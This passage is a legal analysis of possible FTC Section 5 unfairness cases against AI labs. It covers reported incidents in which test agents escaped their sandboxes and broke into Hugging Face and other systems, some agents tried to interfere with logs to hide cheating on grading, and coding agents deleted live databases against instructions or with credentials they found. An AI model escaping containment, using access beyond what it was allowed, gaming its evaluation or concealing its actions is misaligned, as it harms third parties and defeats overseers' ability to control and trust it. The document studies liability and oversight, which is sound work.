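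In its 1980 statement, the FTC also stopped treating "unethical or unscrupulous" conduct as a separate ground for unfairness, because such conduct almost always injured consumers or violated public policy. Some states still use similar language. Sawchak (2012) complained that North Carolina's courts decide unfairness cases with a list of adjectives they can't explain, and urged them to ask whether the victim could reasonably have avoided the injury. A state court could therefore reach a different result from the FTC on the same AI incident.

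A lab might object that unfairness is about how sellers treat buyers, and that an agent that breaks into a company's servers is not selling anything. The 1980 statement gives this argument some support, since it describes most unfairness cases as attempts to stop sellers from obstructing consumers' choices. But in 1985 the D.C. Circuit upheld an FTC rule on harsh terms in consumer loans, rejecting lenders' argument that the FTC could intervene only against deceit, coercion or the withholding of important information.

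### Whether a hacked business is a consumer

Most of the known victims are organizations, but § 45(n) requires injury to "consumers". Businesses can count as consumers when they buy things, as a federal judge in Illinois accepted in *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), a case about small businesses and nonprofits that had leased telephone equipment. But Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents reached it.

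*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) helps the FTC with this difficulty. Neovi's website let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw checks on strangers' accounts. The federal appeals court for the western states held Neovi liable for unfairness, even though the account holders had never dealt with the company. That decision binds trial courts in San Francisco, where both labs are based.

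The FTC would have to combine the two rulings to argue that a hacked business is a consumer even though it bought nothing from the lab. A lab could respond that in 1964 the FTC looked for substantial injury to "consumers (or competitors or other businessmen)", but Congress mentioned only consumers in 1994. The omission suggests that harm to a business as a business isn't enough. This is a decent argument, and it would be stronger if the hacked business were a large technology company than if it were a family firm that uses computers much as a household does.

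The FTC could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on harm to individuals. They include the people whose information was in the database Claude entered, the Hugging Face users whose credentials OpenAI's agents used, and the ChatGPT users whose images appeared online. ChatGPT users are consumers on any reading of the statute. The FTC could then use the costs to businesses as evidence of how serious the failure was.

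### Cleanup costs, exposed data and the meaning of "substantial"

In its 1980 statement, the FTC said it does not pursue trivial or speculative harms, and emotional distress will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Substantial injury usually means financial loss, but an unwarranted risk to health or safety can also qualify. A small loss can be substantial if it affects many people. The pest control company Orkin raised the fees on more than 200,000 contracts that had promised a fixed price for life. Each customer lost little, but together they paid over $7 million extra. In 1988, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the increase was unfair.

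Cleanup after a break-in costs money even if the intruder stole nothing. A company has to find out what the agent touched, replace credentials, rebuild affected machines and perhaps hire outside investigators. In *Neovi* the court counted as harm the time and trouble it took account holders to recover their money, whether or not their banks eventually repaid them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss. Hugging Face has the strongest case for substantial cleanup costs because the agents had reached dozens of its servers. The case for harm to DSEwiki is much weaker, based on public information. Someone may have spent hours deleting the posts, but few people could have relied on a site with about two edits a year.

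The law is less settled on whether exposing data is a substantial injury in itself. LabMD, a medical testing company, had left a file with details of about 9,300 patients open to strangers on a file-sharing network. The FTC could not show that anyone had used the file to harm a patient, but in 2016 its commissioners ruled that exposing sensitive medical information was a substantial injury. An appeals court in Atlanta doubted this when it suspended the FTC's order against LabMD later that year. In 2018 the court threw out the order because it was too vague, without deciding whether the exposure was a substantial injury.

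The contents of the data would therefore matter a great deal in a case against either lab. Several hundred rows of medical records would be much worse than the same number of product codes, and Anthropic has not said what the rows contained. A picture of a user's child would be worse than an AI-generated landscape.

### What "likely to cause" means

The FTC can act before anyone suffers an injury if a practice is "likely to cause" one. In *LabMD*, the administrative judge took "likely" to mean probable and dismissed the complaint. The commissioners reversed him. They said a practice could meet the test if it created a significant risk, and that a lower probability could be enough if the possible harm was very large. They had support in a footnote to the 1980 statement, which accepts "a significant risk of concrete harm". The Atlanta court disagreed in its 2016 ruling, saying that "likely"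 does not cover something with a low likelihood.

For an AI lab, the answer could depend on whether the FTC counts single test runs or the whole testing program. Six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500, so any given run was very unlikely to cause harm. But a lab that carries out hundreds of thousands of runs with the same faulty setup should expect some to go wrong. The FTC would define the practice as running the entire program without adequate containment. That seems more sensible, just as it makes sense to judge a factory's safety over its whole operation rather than a single minute.

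The FTC needs this argument mainly for near misses. For Hugging Face, it can rely on the word "causes" if it proves that the actual injury was substantial.

### Whether the victims could have avoided the injury

Injury is reasonably avoidable if people have reason to expect it and a practical way to prevent it. The court in the Orkin case added that injury may also be reasonably avoidable if people know how to limit the damage afterwards.

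Hugging Face couldn't have expected AI agents in a rival test to attack its servers, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. It detected the attack quickly, which limited the damage, but it still bore the cost of investigating.

The organizations in Anthropic's cases are more open to criticism, because the models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Anthropic could argue that ordinary security would have stopped them. But the 1980 statement acknowledges that almost any injury is avoidable in some sense, for instance if consumers hire experts to test every product, so the test is whether those who suffered the injury could reasonably have avoided it. A business that ignores basic security has a weak claim to sympathy, but it had no particular reason to expect an AI lab's test, and the people listed in its database had no control over its passwords.

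ChatGPT users could have turned training off, and OpenAI might argue that this would have kept their images out of the agents' reach. The opt-out would be a good defense only if OpenAI had explained that an agent might post the images on a public website. Without that explanation, someone who lets a company train on a picture has agreed to a use inside the company and has no reason to expect an agent to publish it.

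### Weighing the injury against the benefits of testing

Testing whether a model can attack computers has obvious benefits. Anthropic says it needs the results to design safeguards before release, and OpenAI gives much the same reason. Both companies remove some safeguards for the tests to learn what the model can do without them. If the only alternative were to release models untested, the tests might be worth the risk of even a serious accident.

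But a lab can usually test a model with better precautions, so the FTC would compare the program the lab ran with a safer version of it. It would count only the benefits that the extra precautions would have prevented. The statute refers to benefits to consumers or competition, so savings to the lab do not count in themselves, but they do count if the lab passes them on through lower prices or better products. Under the 1980 statement, the FTC also considers the wider burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate.

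The agency applied this reasoning to a rare danger in *International Harvester* (1984). Some of the company's tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who loosened the fuel cap. About 1.3 million tractors were involved, and the fault had killed one person and burned eleven others. The FTC found that the company had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers adequately, since the injuries were severe and an effective warning would have cost little in comparison.

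Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab's agents escape from a test and enter the systems of 500 firms. Each firm spends 40 hours on cleanup at $100 an hour, or $4,000, for a total of $2 million. A $200,000 precaution would have prevented the escape. If the escape was certain without the precaution, the lab saved $200,000 by skipping it and cost other companies ten times as much.

Before the test, however, the lab would have known only that an escape was possible. The expected injury is the cleanup cost multiplied by the chance of an escape. The precaution might also make the test slower or less realistic, so the last column of the table reflects an assumed loss to consumers of $1 million in benefits from testing.

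| Chance of escape without the precaution | Expected cleanup cost | Compared with a $200,000 precaution | Compared with $200,000 plus $1 million in lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million | $1.8 million higher | $800,000 higher |
| 50% | $1 million | $800,000 higher | $200,000 lower |
| 10% | $200,000 | Equal | $1 million lower |
| 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 lower | $1.1 million lower |

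*All figures are invented.*

The precaution is worth its direct cost if the chance of an escape is above 10%. If it also reduces the benefits of testing by $1 million, the chance has to be above 60%. The total value of the test does not matter if the lab could have taken the precaution and still learned the same things. For example, a test worth $50 million would not excuse omitting a $200,000 precaution that would not interfere with it.

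Whether a precaution is worth its cost can depend on how many tests it protects. With a 1% chance of escape, one test has an expected cleanup cost of $20,000, which is less than the cost of a $200,000 precaution. But if the lab runs 100 such tests and the same precaution protects all of them, the expected cleanup cost without it is $2 million.

Section 45(n) does not prescribe a numerical formula. The calculation resembles one that Judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence cases in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), and courts treat it as a way to organize the evidence. The hardest figures to estimate would be the chance of a new kind of accident and the value of what the lab learns from a test. The FTC's and the lab's estimates of both could reasonably differ by a factor of ten.

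Anthropic's case looks closer to the top of the table's third column. Anthropic said that checking the internet connections before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thought that telling the model more clearly which systems were off limits would probably have kept it from going online. None of these measures sounds expensive, and none would have made the tests much less useful. Anthropic's best reply is that it had no reason to think an escape was likely because it believed the machines were offline, but that reply would be stronger if someone had checked that they were.

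OpenAI's position was better at first because it had built a sandbox, and the models escaped through a flaw that even the software's maker didn't know about. But the warnings from May onward should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the risk, and therefore the amount worth spending on containment. It could have paused the tests until it understood what had happened. The strict controls it imposed after the break-in show that more precautions were available, though OpenAI said they slowed its research.

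The intrusion itself produced no benefit that OpenAI could weigh against the harm. Most of the agents already had the answers to their tasks. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and their scores did not improve.

### Whether testing an unreleased model affects commerce

In Section 5, commerce mainly means trade between states or with other countries. OpenAI has said the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype it never intended to release. The company could argue that an internal experiment is not commerce because nobody bought or sold anything.

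That argument might have worked before Congress widened the Act's wording in 1975. In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not stop an Illinois candy maker from using an unfair sales method within Illinois, even though it hurt competitors from other states. The 1975 wording also covers local conduct that affects commerce between states.

A court would very probably find that the tests affected commerce, because the agents disrupted an online platform with users across the country. The tests were also part of a commercial business, since labs use the results to decide which safeguards their products need. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in alongside the prototype, and two of the three models in Anthropic's July account, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, are commercial products.

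The FTC may also be able to bring a case when the victims are abroad. Mills listed an Australian government website among those that OpenAI's agents had breached, and DSEwiki is German. Since 2006, Section 5 has covered unfair practices in foreign commerce if they cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involve important conduct there. A test that a lab designed and ran in California would probably meet the second condition. The FTC would still have to show injury to consumers, and a foreign government might not count as one.

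Whether a model has been released matters more to other parts of the case. If it hasn't, the FTC can't point to a paying customer whom the agent harmed or assume that anyone chose to accept the risk.

### When a consumer's own agent does the harm

Suppose that someone asks a shopping agent to compare flights and it buys a nonrefundable ticket. Or an agent that is supposed to tidy a folder deletes the only copies of a family's photos. The user is clearly a consumer and the agent is clearly on the market. The dispute would be about whether the user could have prevented the harm, and what the agent's freedom to act was worth to other users. (Who is responsible for the agent's choice is a separate question.)

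The nearest precedents involve purchases by children. Games that Amazon offered as free let children buy virtual items with their parents' cards, often without a password. The FTC sued, and in 2016 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon had acted unfairly. Parents had little reason to expect that their children could spend money in a free game, and the time parents spent seeking refunds was part of the injury, even though Amazon gave refunds. An agent's developer would be in a similar position if it let the agent buy things by default and did not make this clear.

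A warning can change the result if users learn about the danger in time to avoid it. In a 1990 case over the Gut Buster, a spring-based exercise device, the FTC alleged that the sellers had acted unfairly by failing to disclose that the spring could snap and injure users. A buyer who knew that could have chosen a different device. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is much less useful to someone who has connected an agent to a bank card, because it leaves out that the agent may spend money without asking. A message just before the purchase, with the price and a cancel button, would make most unwanted purchases avoidable.

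Permission settings work in much the same way. If an agent asks before every purchase by default and a user knowingly turns that off, the company has a good defense to a complaint about an ordinary mistake. That defense is weak if the setting was off from the start and hidden three menus deep. Approval requests can also become so frequent that users stop reading them. The FTC might then argue that the company knew from its own data that users approved nearly everything within a second, so the setting offered little protection.

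In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it not to make any changes. He had used the control he had, so Replit would have struggled to argue that he could have avoided the deletion. He was able to restore the data, which made the injury much smaller. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. That kind of precaution inconveniences users very little, whereas asking for permission at every step would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

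The FTC's commissioners have disagreed about this tradeoff before. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million over purchases children made in apps. The FTC alleged that Apple hadn't told parents that entering a password allowed further purchases for 15 minutes. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, arguing that the unwanted purchases were a tiny share of Apple's sales and that the FTC had not properly weighed them against the convenience for everyone else. A company that sells agents could make the same argument if its agent completed millions of purchases correctly for each one that a user did not want. The argument would be stronger for small purchases that are easy to refund than for deleted family photos.

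## Deciding who answers for what an agent does

An agent's break-in can result from the actions of the lab that trained the model, the business that deployed it, the person who typed the instruction and the evaluator who ran the test. Section 5 has no rule for dividing blame among them. The FTC has to show that a particular company's own practice was unfair or deceptive. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has publicly said how he would decide who is responsible.

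### Ferguson's tool argument

Ferguson spoke at a Reuters conference in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, five days before the FTC confirmed its investigation. Asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website, he said he would keep resisting the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He said companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but audit trails (the records of what an agent was told and what it did) would show that people had instructed the agents. He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

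The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law published in 2006, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program can't owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so blaming it leaves the victim with nobody to sue.

The weak point is the word "instructed". OpenAI told its models to attack test targets, not Hugging Face, and as Above the Law pointed out, it clearly meant to keep them contained. Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they were in a simulation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) described a rogue agent as one that may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods outside its authorized scope. Such an agent differs from an ordinary tool because it can choose its own targets.

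But a lab can be responsible without having asked for the break-in. In its tests, OpenAI chose the goal, switched off safeguards and built the sandbox. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argued that the agents in both labs' incidents were following people's instructions to reach a goal by any means necessary. On that view, the lab wrote an instruction that was too broad.

Taken literally, the hammer comparison would also hold ordinary users responsible for what their agents do. Someone who asks an agent to compare flights and ends up with a nonrefundable ticket was, in a sense, holding the hammer. In Bolt's summary of the speech, responsibility is shared among the people who design, instruct and deploy an agent, but Ferguson's quoted words mention only the person who wields the tool. He was answering a question about a lab's agents, so he probably didn't have ordinary users in mind.

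### Intent under Section 5 and under hacking law

Section 5 suits Ferguson's argument because the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to do harm. In an unfairness case over a break-in, the FTC would challenge the lab's decision to run the test with those safeguards and that containment, so any intent attributed to the agent would be irrelevant.

By contrast, the central offenses of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to enter a stranger's system, and the staff running the tests apparently didn't know it was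 happening.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents would produce something like a criminal indictment with a confession included, Johnson reported. But Ohm said prosecutors might struggle to use hacking laws, because lawmakers wrote the intent requirement with human offenders in mind. He named the ban on unfair and deceptive practices and state tort law as possible grounds for holding AI companies accountable in civil courts, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

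The CFAA's recklessness provision applies to someone who recklessly causes damage after intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, so prosecutors still have to prove that the access was intentional. Robert Morris, the graduate student whose worm spread across the early internet in 1988, lost his appeal because he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, even though he hadn't meant to crash them. The labs, by contrast, had meant to keep their agents contained. A victim's lawsuit under the CFAA would face the same obstacle, because the right to sue depends on a violation of the Act, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes.

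Some lawyers think this defense gets weaker with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an escape could say it didn't know its models were capable of it. That is a fair point about recklessness but less convincing about intent, because a company can know that some agent may escape someday without meaning to enter a particular computer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning substantially certain that a crime would occur, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). He doubted that a criminal case would succeed.

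Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant shops on Amazon's site for its users, and won an injunction in March 2026. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. The judges held that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" and not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explained that the assistant could not operate independently and relied on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

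A lab's internal test has no outside user. The lab gives the directions and runs the servers, so the court's reasoning suggests that any access was the lab's. That reasoning doesn't establish the missing intent, though, and the judges noted the limits of their holding. They were also interpreting hacking law, so the decision doesn't settle who is responsible under Section 5.

Another possible route is to treat the agent like an employee, since employers usually pay for harm their staff do at work. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and software has no legal duties to violate. The FTC can avoid this problem by judging the company's conduct directly.

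Even if a court did compare agents to staff, the labs wouldn't gain much. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), a federal appeals court in New York held an encyclopedia seller responsible for its salespeople's false statements even though it had tried to stop them. That precedent would apply most naturally to a sales chatbot that makes false statements to customers. It is less useful for a break-in, but it shows that having prohibited the conduct is a poor defense under Section 5.

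### Harm that passes through other people

The FTC has two main ways to hold a company liable when someone else directly caused the harm. They have different requirements, and only one fits a break-in well.

Under the older doctrine, means and instrumentalities, a company can be liable for supplying others with the means to deceive. The Winsted Hosiery Company labeled underwear "natural wool" when some of it contained as little as 10% wool. The shops that bought it knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't. In 1922 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against Winsted, reasoning that someone who gives another the means of committing a fraud is also a wrongdoer. The case was fairly easy because the labels were already false when they left the factory. A case is much harder when the product is neutral and only some buyers misuse it.

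The means and instrumentalities doctrine depends on deception. An agent that breaks into a server hasn't necessarily deceived a consumer, so the doctrine would add little to a case over Hugging Face. It would matter if a lab's customers used its agents to write scam messages or impersonate a bank.

*FTC v. Neovi* rests on unfairness and is a better fit. Neovi ran a website that let fraudsters draw checks on strangers' bank accounts. Between 2000 and 2006 it froze more than 13,000 user accounts for fraud, which had drawn roughly $400 million in checks. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm and that it had merely provided a service.

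The Ninth Circuit held Neovi responsible in 2010 because it had created and delivered the bad checks itself and had reason to believe that a vast number of them were unauthorized. The court said the FTC didn't have to prove that Neovi actually knew about the harm. It also said that Neovi was liable because its own business practices had injured consumers, not because it had helped someone else break the law.

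*Neovi* would help the FTC most where a lab had been warned. OpenAI, for example, kept testing after its agents reached the internet without permission, and weeks later they attacked Hugging Face. The case against the labs is simpler than the one against Neovi in that no criminal stood between their tests and the victims. It is harder in that a lab facing a new kind of failure may have had only a few odd alerts, while Neovi had thousands of complaints and frozen accounts to learn from.

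A 2009 decision from the federal appeals court in Denver deals with instructions more directly. Accusearch ran a website that sold people's telephone records, and it paid outside researchers who used improper methods to get them. The court held Accusearch itself liable for unfairness because it had asked for legally protected records and had reason to expect that nobody could get them honestly. A business that tells an agent to obtain a competitor's private customer list would be in much the same position, unlike one that asks for a summary of public prices.

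### The Rytr case

The FTC later abandoned its most relevant AI case, which was against Rytr. The company sold a writing assistant with dozens of functions for producing text such as emails, advertisements and blog posts. One function wrote testimonials and reviews. From a few words, it could generate a review containing specific details the user had never supplied. In an example from the complaint, a request about dog shampoo produced a review in which a happy owner said their dog shed less and had a shinier coat.

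The FTC announced its complaint and a proposed settlement on 25 September 2024, two years before Ferguson's remarks in Austin. The complaint charged that Rytr had supplied the means and instrumentalities for deception, and that offering its review-generating function was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC alleged that the function had practically no legitimate use. The consent order banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

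The vote was 3–2. Ferguson dissented, joined by Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner. He argued that people could use the function to draft honest reviews, and that the FTC was treating a general-purpose tool as illegal because somebody might use it for fraud. Unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and in his view the FTC hadn't shown any. The complaint did not identify any fake review that a customer had posted. Ferguson also warned that this kind of enforcement would discourage innovation.

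He did not object to punishing people who post fake reviews. Six weeks earlier, he had joined a unanimous vote for a rule that bans businesses from writing, buying or selling such reviews.

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan covered the FTC's existing orders as well as its investigations. The agency, by then led by Ferguson, reopened the Rytr matter and set the order aside in December 2025. According to Holland & Knight's summary, the FTC reasoned that the complaint didn't describe a violation of Section 5, that an order without an underlying violation didn't benefit the public, and that keeping the order would unduly burden AI innovation.

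The FTC also said the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know its users would break the law with it. The last point is debatable, because a customer who generates tens of thousands of reviews can't have tried that many products, and Rytr could see the volume. But the FTC would still have needed to show what happened to the reviews, which the complaint did not do.

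### Whether the 2026 investigation fits the dissent

Ferguson's position is consistent when applied to the labs' own tests. His Rytr dissent protects a company that made a tool strangers might misuse, while his Austin remarks blame the person using the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic were both maker and user when they tested their own models and harmed other organizations, so the reasoning in the Austin remarks applies to them.

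Most of the facts missing from the Rytr complaint are also present here. Identifiable victims had cleanup costs, and the labs' own systems did the damage, with no customer in between. OpenAI, at least, arguably had reason to know, given its earlier warnings. The FTC would still have to satisfy the unfairness test and might not win, but these facts address the objections Ferguson raised in 2024.

Even so, there is a good case that his attitude has changed. In another dissent soon after the Rytr case, he quoted his own earlier call to give the AI industry "the space to realize its full potential", as Zweifel-Keegan recalled. As late as 15 April 2026, he told lawmakers that the FTC shouldn't be an overarching regulator of AI. He named deceptive AI claims and fraud that uses AI as its priorities, according to Koenig (2026) in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*. Runaway agents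 weren't among them. Less than six months later, the FTC was investigating the whole industry and calling in executives.

His reported view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems is harder to reconcile with the dissent than the investigation is. A rule about release depends on predicting what might happen once customers have the product. He rejected the Rytr order, which rested on the same kind of prediction.

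New facts can justify much of this. In 2024 Ferguson was objecting to speculation about harm, and by September 2026 he had a list of real break-ins. He could also investigate the labs' release decisions without believing that Section 5 covers them, because an investigation is not an accusation. A complaint would be a better test of whether he still holds the views in his dissent. A complaint about Hugging Face would fit the dissent, but blaming OpenAI because criminals might use ChatGPT to attack hospitals would contradict it, unless the FTC could show that the company knew about such use and carried on anyway. A complaint about near misses would also be hard to reconcile with the dissent, since nobody had been injured.

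The labs' lawyers will cite the Rytr decision against the FTC. Courts would not have to follow it, but judges tend to be skeptical when an agency changes its reading of a statute without explaining why.

### A developer testing its own model

An internal test is the clearest of the four situations because one company makes nearly every choice. It trains the model, writes the prompt, removes safeguards, builds the containment and decides when to stop. There's no customer to blame, and the agent can't be blamed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, noted uncertainty over whether the builder of a model or the business using it is at fault, but in an internal test they are the same company.

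The best argument OpenAI could make is that no one would have foreseen its agents coordinating on such a large scale. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The FTC could answer that OpenAI only needed to foresee that agents built to break into systems might escape from one, which it had already seen happen, and didn't need to predict the message board.

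### A business deploying an agent

In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent came from the coding company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a problem with a credential. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the volume that held the database, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*.

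PocketOS instructed the agent, so on the hammer view PocketOS is responsible, although it was also the main victim. But a business in that position has duties to its own customers that it can't pass to its software. If it leaves a powerful credential where any program can find it, and its customers lose data as a result, the FTC could use the same reasoning as in the *Wyndham* case on weak security. The FTC would be unlikely to sue a small company over one accident, however.

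Cursor's responsibility would depend on what it built around the model. If its agent could delete production data by default without asking, the FTC could examine that as a design choice Cursor made for all its customers. Anthropic is further removed. It supplied a general-purpose model that many people use without incident, so the Rytr dissent gives it decent protection. That protection would weaken if Anthropic knew from its own tests that the model often used credentials it came across, and sold it for this kind of work without a warning.

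Contracts between these companies can decide who pays whom. They don't bind the FTC, which can pursue any of them for its own part.

### A user giving an instruction

Section 5 regulates conduct in commerce, so a person who asks an agent to book a holiday is almost never a target, but a user who runs a business can be. A restaurant owner who has an agent post fake reviews of a rival has committed the same deceptive practice as one who writes the reviews personally.

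Users who deliberately send an agent to break into a system are subject to hacking law instead. They have the intent that is missing from the labs' cases, and after the Perplexity decision a court in the western states would probably treat the agent's access as the user's own. Above the Law reported that in June 2026 the White House told the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

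The developer is usually not responsible for this kind of misuse, at least on Ferguson's reading of Section 5. *Neovi* limits that protection. If a lab saw hundreds of accounts using its agent to break into systems and kept serving them, its conduct would start to resemble the check website's.

If a user asks for something lawful and the agent picks an unlawful way to do it, the user has no guilty intent and probably no way of knowing. Stanciuc reported that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, worries that an agent could do what would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. He may be right about criminal law, but Section 5 could fill part of the gap, because the FTC could still ask whether the developer had sold an agent that it should have known would act this way.

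### An outside evaluator running a test

Anthropic wrongly told its models in the prompt that they were offline, but Irregular, the outside evaluator, ran the test environment that was connected to the internet. Each company could be liable for its own carelessness, and the other's carelessness would not be a defense.

Responsibility depends largely on what Anthropic and Irregular told each other. If Irregular had assured Anthropic in writing that the machines were offline, Anthropic's mistake looks more reasonable, although it could still have checked. If Anthropic had asked for a connection and forgotten about it, Anthropic would bear more of the blame. An evaluator could also complain if a lab hadn't told it about earlier escapes by the same model. One of OpenAI's models also entered a real website during an Irregular test, so investigators would want to know whether something in Irregular's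 setup caused both labs' incidents.

Section 5 applies to Irregular, a company, but probably not to METR, a nonprofit. A lab that gave METR a dangerous model with poor instructions would still be answerable for that decision.

### Which logs would settle it

Ferguson's argument relies on audit trails. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this emphasis amounts in practice to a federal standard under which companies will need records of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

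| Situation | The likely dispute | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer testing its own model | Whether the lab had reason to expect an escape | Prompts, logs of agents' actions, sandbox network settings, earlier security alerts and staff's responses to them |
| Business deploying an agent | Who gave the agent the access it misused | Credential and permission records, approval logs, the vendor's default settings on that date |
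| User giving an instruction | Whether the user asked for the harmful act | The full conversation, the user's settings, any confirmation screens and the clicks on them |
| Outside evaluator running a test | Who controlled the internet connection and who knew about it | Network configuration history, the test agreement, messages between the evaluator and the lab |

These records may be incomplete. Painter testified that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by trying to interfere with logs. An investigator would therefore compare the lab's logs with records the agents couldn't reach, such as those of the cloud provider or Hugging Face.

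Access has also been a problem. Common Dreams quoted two experts who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. The FTC's October demands don't depend on that consent. If the logs show that a person told an agent to go after a real target, Ferguson's description will be literally true. If they show that an agent went far beyond a narrow instruction, the FTC will need to argue, as in *Neovi*, that the company ran a dangerous operation and had reason to know it.

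## What the FTC can order and what it can collect

If the FTC proves that a lab violated Section 5, it can order the lab to change its practices, but it usually can't fine the lab for a first violation. News reports are often unclear about this limit. According to Bot Mutiny, ABC News noted that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. That is true of FTC investigations in general, but probably not of a first case that relies on Section 5 alone.

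### Four ways the investigation could end

The FTC could close the investigation. OpenAI has already tightened its testing, injury to consumers would be hard to prove, and the White House has told the agency not to burden AI innovation unduly. Closing it would not clear the labs, because the FTC can reopen an investigation if new evidence appears.

If the FTC acts, a consent order is the most likely result. The company gives up its right to challenge the order in court (FTC, 2025). The agency then takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. A settlement can include terms that a judge might have refused to impose, and it lets the FTC avoid a ruling on awkward questions such as whether a hacked business is a consumer. The company avoids a public trial over its internal emails, which would matter to Anthropic while it is selling shares.

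The FTC could instead file an administrative complaint. Its lawyers would argue the case before an administrative judge, either side could appeal to the commissioners, and the lab could then appeal to a federal court. Section 5 of the FTC Act requires that court to accept the commissioners' findings of fact if evidence supports them, which would help the FTC in a dispute over technical logs. An administrative win is also the first step toward refunds. But the process is slow. The FTC filed its complaint against LabMD, a medical testing company, in August 2013, and an appeals court threw out the resulting order almost five years later, enough time for a frontier lab to replace its models several times.

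The FTC's fastest option is to sue in federal court for an injunction, a court order to stop or change some conduct. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act (*False advertisements; injunctions and restraining orders* in the U.S. Code) allows such a suit when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. It would suit a false safety claim that is still on a lab's website better than the break-ins of 2026, because the break-ins are over.

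The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, read those words strictly in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019). The FTC had accused a drug company of abusing government petitions to delay a cheaper competitor, but it sued about five years after the conduct ended. According to a Congressional Research Service summary posted by FAS, the court held that a past violation and a likelihood of recurrence were not enough. It added that the FTC could still pursue past violations through an administrative case.

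California's federal courts may be more favorable to the FTC. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit said a judge could issue an injunction if past wrongs were likely to recur. The FTC can sue wherever a company does business, so it would not need to sue a lab in Philadelphia.

### Why a first violation usually brings no penalty

A company pays a civil penalty to the government as punishment, while redress goes to the people the company harmed. Section 5 does not impose a civil penalty for a first violation. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit tells advertisers that the FTC can't normally collect penalties just because an advertisement was deceptive, but it can if the advertiser breaks an FTC rule or consent order. This is somewhat fair, because "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad words and an order specifies exactly what a company must stop doing.

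| What the company did | Civil penalty | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| Violated Section 5 for the first time | No | Only after a final administrative order, and only for dishonest or fraudulent conduct |
| Broke an FTC rule, or a statute that works the same way | Yes, if it knew or should have known | Yes |
| Broke an FTC order against it | Yes | A court can add further relief |
| Did what the FTC had ruled illegal in a contested case against someone else | Yes, if it actually knew | Not by this route alone |

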